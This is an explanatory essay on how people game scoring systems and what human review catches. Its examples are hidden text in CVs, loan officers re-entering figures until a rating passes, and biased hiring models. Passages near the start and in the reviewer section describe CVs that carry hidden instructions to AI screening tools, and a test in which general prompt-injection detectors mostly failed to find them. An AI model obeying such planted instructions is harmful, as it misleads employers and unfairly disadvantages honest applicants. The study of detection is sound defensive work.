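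More than 90% of the hidden text consisted of qualifications, most often lists of skills, rather than instructions to a model. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, when the target was a simple keyword search. In the employers' databases, the share of CVs with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Kingery (2026) writes in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an article for Duke, that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. This looks like a count of CVs, which can grow with the volume of applications even while the share falls.

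The study did not test whether hidden text works. The researchers had no record of who got an interview, and they chose not to experiment on live hiring systems because doing so might have harmed applicants. The available evidence is anecdotal. The Star describes a graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 after adding hidden text. This is one person's account, and she may have applied for different jobs or at a better time. By contrast, a recruiter at the software company Commercetools finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the applicants who use it.

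Kingery reports that some applicants may have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text, and many of the false alarms came from decorative design or file conversion. An employer that automatically rejected every CV flagged for hidden text would therefore turn away some people who had done nothing wrong.

### Applications written by AI

Employers used to learn something from a tailored cover letter, even if every sentence was flattery, because it took time to write. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a demanding action can work as a signal when it is easier for able people than for others. Only able people then find it worth doing, so employers can learn from who does it. In the lender example, the effort needed to raise the score would itself separate good applicants from bad ones.

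In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short digital jobs. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each application engaged with the job advertisement, and measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the advertisement and the application.

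Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employers on Freelancer.com valued applications tailored to the job, and with good reason, because more tailored applications reflected more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring helped an application as much as lowering the bid by $26. After ChatGPT's release, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the work. Freelancer.com introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and among applications written with it, the more tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

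Other things also changed between the two periods compared here, such as the average number of applications per job, which rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 after. To isolate the loss of the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if written applications carried no information at all. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed those shifts in the real market, and the simulation is an extreme case. Even so, the damage would plausibly be large, because the other things employers could see, such as a worker's reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability.

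In the same simulation, employers were better off by less than 1%, because a 5% fall in average wages more than made up for the weaker hires. Workers as a group lost 4%. Employers in a market like this have less reason to repair the signal than their best applicants do. That may not hold for permanent jobs, where a poor hire is harder to undo than on a $100 coding task.

An AI-written letter can game the score without containing anything false, if it makes the applicant look more careful or more interested than they are. A higher cut-off can't restore what letters used to reveal about applicants. If 10 points cost 20 cents instead of €20, an applicant with €100 can buy 5,000 points instead of 50, and the people who fail are the ones who wrote their own letters. Employers on Freelancer.com couldn't see who had used the site's writing tool, but knowing would not have helped them much, because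 a good programmer may also prefer to let software write the letter.

### Scores built to withstand gaming

Many lenders in developing countries score people by how they use their phones, because applicants often have no formal credit history. In 2018 an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan. Borrowers learn which phone habits raise their credit limit and adopt them. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) reports that several lenders restricted lending after such manipulation. This presumably made it harder to borrow for people who had not gamed the score, too.

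Lenders usually try to keep their scoring rules secret and retrain the model when it stops working. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak, and that outsiders can often work them out from who gets accepted. A lender that relies on retraining also discovers each new form of gaming by making bad loans. Lenders can instead measure how easily people can change each input and build that into the score from the start.

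Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, describe a field experiment that tried this in Nairobi. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones but not what they said or wrote. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid cash rewards. The experiment had three stages:

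1. In some weeks participants had no reason to change their behaviour, which showed how they normally used their phones.
2. In other weeks the app offered each person a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for every text sent in the evening. The size of the response showed how easy that behaviour was to change.
3. Finally, the app paid people according to whether a scoring rule classed them as, for example, high earners. Some knew only what the rule was trying to predict. Others saw the formula in plain language, with sliders that showed what they would earn for different behaviour.

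Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* estimates that, for the same number of extra actions, making calls was about 14 times as costly as sending texts, and receiving calls was about 30 times as costly. Complex patterns, such as the variation in how long someone talks, were harder to fake than simple averages. An ordinary scoring model does not account for these differences and gives most weight to whatever best predicted the outcome in the past. The researchers' alternative gave less weight to behaviour that was easy to change, which made it fit the old data slightly less well.

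In the newest results, from *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), revealing the formula reduced the performance of the ordinary rules by 23%, but that of the robust rules by only 9.3%. The estimates are fairly imprecise, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. They still matter to the argument over disclosure, because the robust rules in this experiment kept most of their accuracy after the formula was revealed, and companies often say that they can't explain a score without helping people to game it.

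A bank may not get the same result. The researchers were predicting things like income and intelligence, not repayment, and phone use predicted them poorly. In the 2020 version, a dozen measures together explained about 2% of the variation in income. A lender would also have to run similar trials on its own customers, and repeat them when people found easier ways to change a behaviour. The researchers did make their test harder by holding focus groups to find effective ways to change behaviour and discussing these with participants.

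The experiment also found that gaming is easier for some people than for others, whereas the lender example gave every applicant the same costs. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy as people at the 10th. An applicant who pays €8 instead of €20 for 10 points can buy 125 points for €100, enough to reach the raised cut-off of 650 from an honest score of 525. Any single cut-off high enough to keep that person out would also reject honest applicants who find gaming more expensive. Skilled gamers would also be hard to identify in advance, since people who rated their own technical skills highly had an advantage of only about 10%.

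### What a reviewer can and can't catch

Human review works best on claims that can be checked against outside evidence. Degrees, previous jobs and income all leave records outside the application, and a reviewer with time to consult them makes faking much harder, provided the reviewer has no stake in approving the case. An interviewer can also probe claims that have no paper record. For example, they can ask an applicant who lists a programming language on a CV how they used it, and a convincing answer takes far more preparation than adding the language to the CV. The interviewer has to know the subject, or they will mistake confidence for knowledge. These conclusions are based on how the checks work, not on tests with false claims.

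Software is needed to find hidden text in CVs, because a person reading the page would notice it only by accident. The Star reports that the British recruiter Louis Taylor found an instruction to a chatbot in one CV only because he had reformatted the document. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors of prompt injection on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text, and none worked well. One found seven of the 100 and another found five. The third found 87 but also flagged nearly all of the CVs without hidden text. Hidden qualifications look like any others once a computer has extracted the text, so a detector has to compare the text with what a reader would see. A person is still useful for deciding whether a flagged passage is a deception or a leftover from a template.

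Neither helps much against information that is true but no longer informative. An applicant for one of the Kenyan rewards who made more calls really did make them, so a reviewer would find the phone records in order. The AI-written cover letter may be accurate in every detail. The company has to change what it measures, which is a task for system-level oversight rather than case review. It can give less weight to inputs that are easy to alter, or ask for something that is hard to produce without the ability in question, such as a supervised sample of work.

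Reviewers who are good at catching false claims may still not deter many people from making them. Suppose acceptance is worth €100 to an applicant, and a reviewer catches and rejects 95% of those who lie to reach the cut-off. An attempt is then worth €5 on average. That is too little to make forging a payslip worthwhile, but enough for an applicant who can add a false skill to a CV in a minute. Rejection is also a weak penalty for somebody the company would have rejected anyway.

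The review is of limited value to honest applicants because it happens after the scores determine who gets an interview. If an employer interviews the 100 applicants with the highest scores and ten of them got there by gaming the score, a skilled interviewer may find all ten and keep the company from hiring them. But the ten people the gamers pushed out of the top 100 still don't get an interview unless the employer goes back to the list.

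## Staff paid for volume and reviewers paid for caution

A loan officer who enters an applicant's figures can see the rating immediately, change a figure and try again, whereas applicants usually fill in a form once and wait. The officer also often earns more if the application passes. Agarwal and Ben-David (2013), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, cite US labour statistics from 2012 showing that most loan officers received a salary plus a bonus based on how much they lent. Officers paid this way have a motive to manipulate the score, and a lender that monitors only applicants will miss it.

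### A rating that officers could run again

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied a large European bank that had taken nearly all human judgement out of its consumer lending. The data cover all 242,011 applications that 5,634 loan officers handled between May 2008 and June 2010, of which 116,969 became loans. The officer entered the applicant's details, and software returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The rating combined a credit bureau score, personal details such as age, the applicant's history with the bank, and a financial score based on income, costs, assets and liabilities. If the rating was worse than the cut-off, the software rejected the application and the officer could not override it.

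Officers could change what they had entered and request a new rating, even though the rule on overrides was about as strict as supporters of such limits could want.

They had good reason to. On top of a fixed salary, an officer could earn a bonus of up to 25% of salary, based on the volume and terms of the loans and not on whether borrowers repaid. Officers earned a fee for each successful application, which averaged about 20 times what they gained by improving a rating by one notch. They therefore gained far more from getting an application past the cut-off than from any other improvement. The bank also ranked its officers against each other at least once a week. After the bank made a loan, another department took it over.

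Nobody checked individual applications before the bank granted the loans. Officers had to file documents such as a salary certificate, and the risk department later inspected a random sample. That made it risky to invent income, but an officer could understate an applicant's debts simply by leaving one out.

Berg and colleagues give the example of a €4,000 loan from 4 May 2009, when the cut-off was 11:

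| Attempt | Time | Monthly income | Liabilities | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4:03:24 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 2 | 4:14:28 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 3 | 4:15:00 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passes, but the officer rejects it manually |
| 4 | 4:15:31 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 5 | 4:16:23 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Approved |

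An honest correction might explain one change to the liabilities, but it can't easily explain three changes in 90 seconds that end at the figure that passes. The officer may have wanted the smallest reduction that would work, found that €19,000 was still too high, and gone back to €10,000.

An underwriter who opened this file the next day would have seen a borrower with €10,000 of debts and an acceptable rating, because the bank's main systems kept only the last attempt. The economists could see the earlier ones because a separate risk-management system had stored them all. Most officers didn't know these records existed, and the risk department had rarely used them.

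Officers made 442,255 attempts in total, an average of 1.83 per application, though at least half of the applications needed only one. On 1 January 2009, the bank grew worried about the economy and tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 without lowering its officers' sales targets. The number of attempts then shifted with the cut-off, which would not have happened if officers had only been correcting typing errors. An application that first came out at 12 passed under the old rule but missed the new cut-off by one. Officers ran such applications 1.93 times on average before the change and 2.76 times after it. For applications that first came out at 11, which passed under both rules, the average rose only from 1.81 to 1.93. For those at 15, which had missed the old cut-off by one and now missed by four, it fell from 3.23 to 2.73.

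About 16% of the applications that failed at the first attempt had passed by the last one, or roughly 5,600 of 35,000 based on the number of applications in each rating class. The improvement came from the financial score, which depended on figures the officer entered. The credit bureau score and the applicant's account history barely changed.

Loans that took more attempts also defaulted more often. While the cut-off was 14, 12.15% of borrowers rated exactly 14 defaulted within a year if the officer had made more than two attempts, compared with 7.09% if the officer had made two or fewer. At the later cut-off of 11, the rates were 10.11% and 7.83%. The difference was not statistically significant in the other rating classes. If extra attempts were just a sign of complicated finances, they should have predicted default in those classes too, so it looks more as if officers altered figures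 when the outcome depended on it.

Across all loans, Berg and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of attempts was associated with a default rate 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher. The average default rate was 2.49%, so this is a relative increase of 12% to 16%, though their introduction gives 10% to 15%. Defaults were also more common when the attempts came in quick succession and when the officer had reduced the applicant's costs or debts.

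The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), estimates that the incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points, for example from 10% to 8.5%. Manipulation was widespread, and low-performing officers did more of it towards the end of the year. The economists conclude that a bank must either fix the incentives or have reliable ways to detect altered figures.

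The bank could have detected this without having anyone read every file. It already had a record of each attempt and could have searched for applications in which the debts fell by half between a rejection and an approval. Such system-level oversight costs much less than a second reviewer. It would become less effective once officers heard about it, because those who knew the rating system well could enter the lower figure the first time.

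### What changes when only the pay changes

The European bank paid all its officers by volume, so its records can't show how they would have behaved on a salary. An American bank compared the two kinds of pay in 2005. It had been paying its small-business loan officers a fixed salary, and it moved about half of those in its New England division to pay based on how much they lent, leaving the rest on salary.

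Agarwal and Ben-David compared the two groups using more than 30,000 applications over two years. The bank had assigned officers to the groups based on which of two older personnel computer systems they belonged to. This was not random, but it was unrelated to their performance. The groups received similar applications and had made similar decisions the year before. With volume pay, officers became 31% more likely to approve a loan, and the loans they approved were 15% larger. The share of borrowers who defaulted within a year rose by 1.2 percentage points, or 28%.

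The bank got some of the results it was paying for. Decisions took half as long, and over a third fewer customers turned down an offer. A later revision of the paper, *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, describes the experiment as having officers seek out borrowers, and again reports more lending, larger loans and more defaults.

Unlike their European counterparts, these officers had considerable discretion. They interviewed the business owner and gave each application a risk rating based on their own opinion. After the change in pay, this rating counted for about twice as much in approval decisions, and the average rating improved. But it contained no additional information about who would default. Officers on volume pay were also more likely to approve a loan in the second half of the month, when one more loan added more to their bonus. Agarwal and Ben-David estimate that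 the riskiest of the new loans lost money for the bank, because it charged those borrowers about the same interest as safer ones.

Paying officers for volume therefore damaged lending at both banks. The New England bank trusted its officers' judgement, and they judged applicants too generously. Officers at the European bank changed the figures instead, because the bank had removed their discretion.

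The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why this is hard to avoid. In their theory, when an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks, rewarding those tasks draws effort away from the rest, even if the employer cares about the rest just as much. A bank, for example, can count the borrowers a loan officer finds but can't easily observe how carefully the officer checks their figures.

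Suppose a loan officer works 40 hours a week. A loan takes two hours if the officer accepts the applicant's figures and four if the officer checks them, so the officer can make 20 unchecked loans or ten checked ones. A good loan earns the bank €300, a default costs it €5,000, and the default rate is 5% without checks and 1% with them. On average, the bank makes €700 from the unchecked loans (19 × €300 − €5,000) and €2,470 from the checked ones (9.9 × €300 − 0.1 × €5,000). But at a commission of €20 per loan, the officer earns €400 for the unchecked loans and €200 for the checked ones, and a higher commission would widen that gap.

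Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for the tasks that compete with it, and that a fixed salary is sometimes best. They also concluded that an employer can instead assign the easily measured tasks to separate employees, who receive strong incentives, and pay a salary to those who do the rest.

Loan officers screen more carefully when their pay depends on how their loans turn out, according to research that Berg cites in his later study of mortgages, but the effect weakens when the reward comes long after the decision. A bank may need a year or more to learn whether a loan was good, and the officer may have left by then.

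### Lenders that look only at what the buyer sees

A company that sells the loans it makes can behave like a loan officer on commission. The buyer sets its price from a credit score and some ratios. The price is not affected by anything else the lender might learn, such as that the borrower's job is at risk or that somebody has inflated the value of the house.

Suppose a $300 interview saves a lender an average of $1,000 in losses per application. A lender that keeps all its loans will conduct the interview. A lender that sells 80% of its loans saves only $200 per application on average, so it will skip the interview, as will any lender that sells more than 70%. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) argue in *The failure of models that predict failure* that this happened in the American market for subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records. They studied mortgages issued between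 1997 and 2006, when lenders sold a growing share to investors.

If lenders stopped looking beyond the figures that investors saw, those figures should have explained more of the variation in interest rates over time, and they did. The borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house explained 3% of the variation in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006, according to the 2009 working paper of the same title.

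This also undermined the statistical models that investors and rating agencies used to predict defaults, because those models were fitted to loans made before the change. In the earlier years, some borrowers with poor scores had got loans because a lender had looked into their circumstances and found them reliable. Later borrowers with the same scores had not been checked in this way, and more of them defaulted. The economist Robert Lucas had pointed out in the 1970s that a statistical relationship can break down when people change their behaviour.

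Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults on later loans. The model predicted too few, and its errors grew as lenders sold more of their loans. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores, small deposits and little documentation, about whom a lender could have learned most by asking. Falling house prices towards the end of the period would have raised defaults however carefully lenders had behaved, but about half of the error remained after the economists allowed for this.

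Kiefer and Mayock dispute how much of this the sale of loans can explain in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (2020). They tested default models on millions of American mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016. A traditional statistical model and a machine-learning one both became inaccurate on loans from other years, even after 2008, when the private market for bundled mortgages had virtually disappeared. They think the more general cause is that the economy keeps changing how a borrower's recorded details relate to the events that lead to default. Training on a mix of good and bad years made the traditional model more stable but did little for the machine-learning one.

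Their objection is good, but it doesn't rule out the original explanation. Lenders went on selling mortgages to government-backed buyers such as Fannie Mae after 2008, so those years don't show how models perform when lenders keep their loans. A changing economy also doesn't obviously explain why interest rates came to follow the reported figures much more closely. Selling loans probably made a fragile kind of model worse.

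An extra reviewer at such a lender would not have helped much. The lender received the same price for a loan whether or not anyone had checked the borrower's circumstances, so it had no reason to pay a reviewer or act on what the reviewer found. Lenders that approved government-backed loans for a fee during the pandemic were in a similar position.

### A second person with a different job

Many banks keep the volume bonus and add a second employee who does not receive it. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, measured this second employee's effect. His data cover 76,372 applications between February 2008 and September 2011 at a major European bank that kept its mortgages instead of selling them.

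From the details that the loan officer entered, software calculated a rating, from 1 to 12, and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan divided by the value of the home. (The ratio can exceed 100% if the bank also lends the money for taxes and the broker's fee.) The two numbers sorted applications into the familiar traffic-light groups:

- Green applications needed only the loan officer's approval. There were 67,860 of them.
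- Yellow applications, 8,512 in all, also needed the approval of a risk manager.
- The software rejected red applications, those with a rating of 9 or worse. They made up less than 1% of the total, and Berg left them out.

The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. They received the documents electronically, including the income statement and the home valuation. They asked the loan officer questions by phone or email and usually decided within a day or two. Each risk manager always dealt with the same branches, so they could learn which loan officers to trust.

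Loan officers at this bank earned more if they lent more. Risk managers received a fixed salary, and if too many loans defaulted, the bank blamed them, not the loan officers. The risk managers could not refuse everyone, because they had implicitly committed to accepting a certain share of applications. In practice they accepted about 80%.

Berg describes several decisions by risk managers. One applicant rented out a flat, and the application counted the rent twice and used the gross amount, which included heating and utilities. The risk manager corrected the figures and refused the loan. Another applicant, a 33-year-old IT specialist who had moved to Europe 18 months earlier, would be spending 60% of her net income on the mortgage. A risk manager approved the loan because she had a permanent visa, €100,000 of her own money and skills that local employers wanted, and could extend the term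 if the payments became too high.

Before looking at the results, Berg set out three hypotheses about the effect of such a reviewer:

- **Models are superior to experts.** Decades of psychological research have found that people generally predict worse than a statistical formula. Risk managers who depart from the rating would then make lending worse.
- **Hidden costs of control.** In experiments, some people make less effort when they feel that someone is controlling them. Loan officers might then screen less carefully because they know that a risk manager will look at the application.
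- **Efficient advocacy.** Two employees with different goals may produce a better decision than one employee who has to balance both.

The third hypothesis draws on Holmström and Milgrom's idea of dividing the work, and on a 1999 theory by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole. They considered an organisation that can't observe how hard its employees look for information and can reward them only according to the decision it reaches. If an employee has to find the arguments on both sides and has found a good one for a loan, they have little reason to look for one against it, because the second would cancel out the first and leave the decision where it started. The organisation can instead appoint one employee who gains if it says yes and another who gains if it says no. Courts do this with prosecutors and defence lawyers, and the Catholic Church did it with the "devil's advocate", who argued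 against making someone a saint.

### How Berg measured the effect

Comparing green and yellow loans directly would be misleading, because risk managers dealt with the riskier borrowers. Within two years, 3.18% of yellow loans defaulted, compared with 2.81% of green loans. Berg therefore used two methods to compare similar borrowers whom the bank had treated differently.

Until April 2009, an application needed a risk manager's approval only if the loan was larger than the value of the home. In May 2009, the bank extended review to applications with a rating of 6 to 8 and a loan-to-value ratio between 90% and 100%, and to those with a rating of 8 and a ratio between 72% and 90%. These are the shares of borrowers with a ratio between 90% and 100% who defaulted within two years:

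| Rating | Applications before May 2009 | Applications from May 2009 | Did the bank add a risk manager? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.36% | 4.36% | No |
| 6 | 14.15% | 2.54% | Yes |
| 7 | 17.44% | 3.46% | Yes |
| 8 | 15.97% | 4.84% | Yes |

Defaults fell in every row, partly because the economy was recovering, but they fell further where the bank had added a risk manager. At a rating of 5, without the added risk manager, the later default rate was 47% of the earlier one. At a rating of 6, with one, it was 18%. Dividing 0.18 by 0.47 gives 0.38, which suggests that review cut defaults by about 60% beyond the general improvement. Berg's estimates for all the affected groups together are similar, with the odds of default falling by 59% to 61% with or without adjustments for the borrower and the loan.

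This method would fail if something else in May 2009 had helped only the affected groups. Berg therefore also compared borrowers on either side of the new threshold during the same period. Before May 2009, borrowers with a rating of 6 defaulted a little more often than those with a 5, as expected from their slightly higher risk. Afterwards they defaulted less. Berg estimated that review reduced the odds of default at the threshold by 66%, or about 2.8 percentage points. Other characteristics of the borrowers and their loans did not change abruptly there, and staff at the bank confirmed that it did not use the threshold for pricing or anything else. Berg's 2015 published version reports an overall reduction in default rates of more than 50%.

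Altered inputs could distort the second comparison. A loan officer who expected a risk manager to refuse a weak application with a rating of 6 might have changed a figure to turn it into a 5. This would have added weak borrowers to the 5s and made the 6s look better by comparison, even if the risk managers had done nothing. Berg had a record of what each officer first entered, so he repeated the analysis with the original ratings and ratios. The estimated effect fell from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9.

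Manipulation therefore seems to explain only a small part of the result. But the corrected estimate is less certain and is statistically significant only at the 10% level. It also can't correct for officers who knew the thresholds well enough to enter a convenient figure at the first attempt. The comparison over time is less exposed to this problem, but officers could also have started moving weak applications out of the affected groups after May 2009.

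### The borrowers who were refused

A bank could cut its default rate to zero by refusing everyone, so a lower rate does not prove that the risk managers made good decisions. Among yellow applications, 28% ended in a loan, compared with 43% of green ones, and some of the people who account for that difference would have repaid.

Berg makes a rough estimate of how many. Let *p* be the default rate that the yellow applicants would have had without review. If review halves the rate among those who get a loan and a third of applicants are refused, the refused group must have a default rate of 2*p*, because

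2/3 × *p*/2 + 1/3 × 2*p* = *p*

With *p* at about 5%, 10% of the refused applicants would have defaulted over two years. Berg writes 15%, which does not follow from his formula but would if the risk managers had refused only one applicant in five, close to the share he reports elsewhere. The true figure could be anywhere around 10% to 15%.

The refusals made sense for the bank at either default rate. A rate of 10% to 15% over two years is 5% to 7.5% a year. The bank expected to recover about 69% of the money when a yellow loan defaulted, so it would have lost around 1.5% to 2.3% of the amount lent each year, against a margin of about 1%. Berg's own calculation ignores these recoveries, which makes the refusals look even better for the bank. But at the same default rates, 85% to 90% of the people the risk managers refused would have kept up their payments for at least two years. Some of them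 presumably got a mortgage elsewhere.

The calculation also assumes that risk managers reduced defaults only by refusing people. If so, and if they refused one in five, the people they refused must have been six times as likely to default as those they accepted (15% against 2.5%). That would take remarkably good judgement, since the risk managers had never met the borrowers. Loan officers may also have prepared applications more carefully, or dropped hopeless ones, because they knew risk managers would ask questions. In a 2014 talk in Chicago, Berg suggested that the devil's advocate had worked this way. His presence was enough to make the other side behave, so the Church rarely turned a candidate down.

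Review can also have the opposite effect. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, studied 10,568 ratings of small businesses at six banks. When a colleague had to approve a rating, loan officers proposed higher ones, and the colleague reversed only part of the inflation. Officers have a reason to inflate a rating if they expect a reviewer to lower it. The officer's opinion could affect these ratings, and an opinion is harder to check than the documents, such as payslips, that the mortgage bank's risk managers worked from.

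Berg's study also covers one bank at an unusual time. Default rates were high in 2008 and early 2009, so reviewers had more bad loans to find than in a normal year. Two years is a short time in the life of a mortgage. Because the bank kept its loans, it bore the losses from defaults and had a strong reason to listen to its risk managers.

### The reviewer or the reviewer's pay

The risk managers may have helped because a second person looked at the application, or because that person gained nothing from approving it. The evidence so far fits either explanation.

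A person's presence does not by itself prevent bad loans. Loan officers handled all 242,011 consumer applications and could see when the figures were wrong, and in some cases had made them wrong themselves. The New England officers interviewed business owners, and their decisions got worse when the bank changed their pay. But all these officers were the first to handle an application, so neither study shows what a second person would have done.

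Berg tried to rule out two other explanations. If risk managers helped because they had more experience than loan officers, they should have made the most difference to inexperienced officers' work, but they made about the same difference to everyone's. Loan officers might also go easy on customers they have known for years, but review helped no more with existing customers than with new ones. Berg concluded that the different incentives were responsible. In his talk he summarised the arrangement as "same information, different incentives", though if anything the loan officers knew more, since they had met the applicants.

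These tests rule out some explanations but don't confirm the one that remains. Berg measured the experience of loan officers, not of risk managers, who may have skills that even a veteran loan officer lacks. Risk managers also had more time for each decision and reviewed figures someone else had entered, which makes mistakes easier to spot. A bank could separate these influences by randomly sending some yellow applications to a salaried risk manager, some to a second loan officer on commission, and the rest to nobody, but none of these studies did that.

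The incentives still probably account for most of the gain. Rent that appears twice is easy to find for anyone who wants to find it, but a loan officer on commission has a reason to overlook it, and so would a second officer on the same commission. The New England experiment, which changed only how the same staff were paid, shows how strong that influence can be. People still contributed something that a change of incentives alone could not, because no rule in the rating system would have approved the IT specialist based on her visa and skills.

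This also helps explain why the risk managers improved on the bank's model while the hiring managers studied by Hoffman and colleagues did worse than theirs. A hiring manager could pick a favourite for private reasons and generally did not supervise that person afterwards. The risk managers had no personal stake in any borrower, and the bank held them responsible for defaults. They could also refuse a loan the model would have allowed, but nobody at the bank could approve an application the software had marked red.

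It is less clear how far a reviewer's goals should differ from those of other staff. Dewatripont and Tirole's theory calls for a reviewer who wants to say no, while Holmström and Milgrom's requires only one whose pay does not depend on saying yes. The risk managers were in between, since their salaries were neutral but they took the blame for any defaults. Paying reviewers for each refusal would give them an incentive to reject good borrowers, and those mistakes would never show up in the company's default rate. The informal commitment to accept a certain share of applications guarded against this only roughly, because it limited how many people the risk managers refused but not which ones.

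The arrangement did give mortgage applicants someone to argue for them. The loan officer earned more if the loan went through and so had a reason to answer the risk manager's questions, even while caring less about whether the applicant could afford the loan. A job applicant with a low score usually has no such advocate, because a recruiter can fill the vacancy with someone else.

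## Whether reviewers notice a biased score or a wrong objective

The risk managers in Berg's study could catch rent that a loan officer had counted twice, because the mistake was in the file. A model that has learned the wrong thing may leave no mistake in the file. Even if a job applicant's details are all correct and the software works as designed, the score can be a poor guide to who would do the job well.

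### How a model learns the wrong objective

To train a model to pick good workers, a company has to use data it has recorded, and the easiest record to find is whom it hired before. Suppose 1,000 people applied for a job, half of them men and half women, and 200 in each group would have done it well. Managers hired 150 of the men and 75 of the women. The company labels those 225 people "yes" and the other 775 "no", and trains a model to predict the label. Men were twice as likely as women to be labeled "yes", so anything that distinguishes men from women helps the model make that prediction. The model learns whom the managers used to choose, which is the usual explanation for why Amazon's recruiting tool discriminated against women.

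Deleting the gender field doesn't solve this, because other details, such as a career break or membership of a women's sports club, partly indicate gender. The usual test won't reveal the problem. Developers set aside some of the old records and check how often the model's predictions match them, but those records contain the same managers' decisions, so a model that copies the preference for men scores higher than one that ignores it.

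The company could train on something closer to the work, such as supervisors' ratings, but it has those only for the people it hired.

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, uses a proxy objective that is further from good work. Its recruiters search a database for people who might suit an employer's vacancy and contact them. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers then hire. It trained its recommendation software on replies in which the people contacted could say whether they liked the suggested job. Someone may like a job and be bad at it. The recruiters' earlier choices also shaped the training data, because only people they had contacted could reply. The software recommends proportionally fewer women than men. Kaya and Bogers suspect that it learned this from the years when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

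### What one rejected application can't show

Suppose a score passes 300 of 500 applicants from one group and 225 of 500 from another. The pass rates are 60% and 45%, a ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths test for adverse impact. At the first group's rate, another 75 people from the second group would have passed.

A recruiter who opens one of the second group's 275 rejected applications might see two years of experience where most successful applicants had three. The rejection looks reasonable, and so do the other 274. Even a recruiter who knew that 75 too many had been rejected couldn't identify them, because the excess appears only in the difference between the two groups' rejection rates.

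Splitting up the work makes the pattern even harder to see. If ten recruiters each receive 50 random applicants from each group, their batches will differ by chance, and on average more than a third of the recruiters will see a ratio of at least four-fifths. Across all 1,000 applicants, a gap this large would almost never arise by chance. To notice it, the recruiters would also have to know who belongs to which group, and some employers hide that from them to prevent discrimination.

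A ratio of 0.75 gives the company a reason to check whether a third year of experience makes anyone better at the job. The score may still be fair, since more people in one group may have had the experience the job requires.

### How often an override fixes a mistake

Reviewers catch some errors, and signal detection theory offers a way to work out whether they catch enough. It describes a reviewer by sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, and threshold, which is how much doubt they need before intervening. A reviewer with a lower threshold catches more errors but also overturns more correct recommendations. Only greater sensitivity lets a reviewer catch more errors while overturning fewer correct recommendations.

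Suppose software makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and overturns 5% of the correct ones:

- 60% × 200 = 120 errors fixed
- 5% × 9,800 = 490 correct recommendations overturned

Only 120 of the 610 overrides, about 20%, fix an error. Without review, the company would have made 200 wrong decisions. With review, it makes 570, consisting of 80 that the reviewer missed and 490 that the reviewer introduced. The reviewer leaves 95% of the correct recommendations alone, but there are so many of those that the remaining 5% outnumber the errors fixed. Review would reduce the number of wrong decisions only if the reviewer overturned fewer than about 1.2% of the correct recommendations.

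The company could tell the reviewer to intervene only when very sure, or it could provide better information, such as a phone call to a previous employer:

| Reviewer | Errors fixed | Correct recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| As above | 120 | 490 | 570 |
| More cautious, same sensitivity | 50 | 49 | 199 |
| More sensitive | 120 | 49 | 129 |

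The third row uses the bell-shaped distributions standard in the theory. With caution alone, the reviewer has almost no effect, while better information cuts wrong decisions by about a third.

The result also depends on how accurate the software is. If 2,000 of the 10,000 recommendations were wrong, the original reviewer would fix 1,200 of them and spoil 400 correct ones, so the number of wrong decisions would fall from 2,000 to 1,200. Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. When 200 recommendations are wrong, the original reviewer is worth having only if fixing a mistake does more than four times as much good as spoiling a correct decision does harm.

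In the biased batch, a reviewer who reads one file at a time can barely detect the bias. Suppose a recruiter overturns a fifth of all rejections more or less at random. That adds 40 people to the first group's 300 and 55 to the second group's 225. The ratio rises to 280/340, or 0.82, so the batch now passes the four-fifths test, even though the recruiter hasn't identified any unfair rejections and the score is as biased as before.

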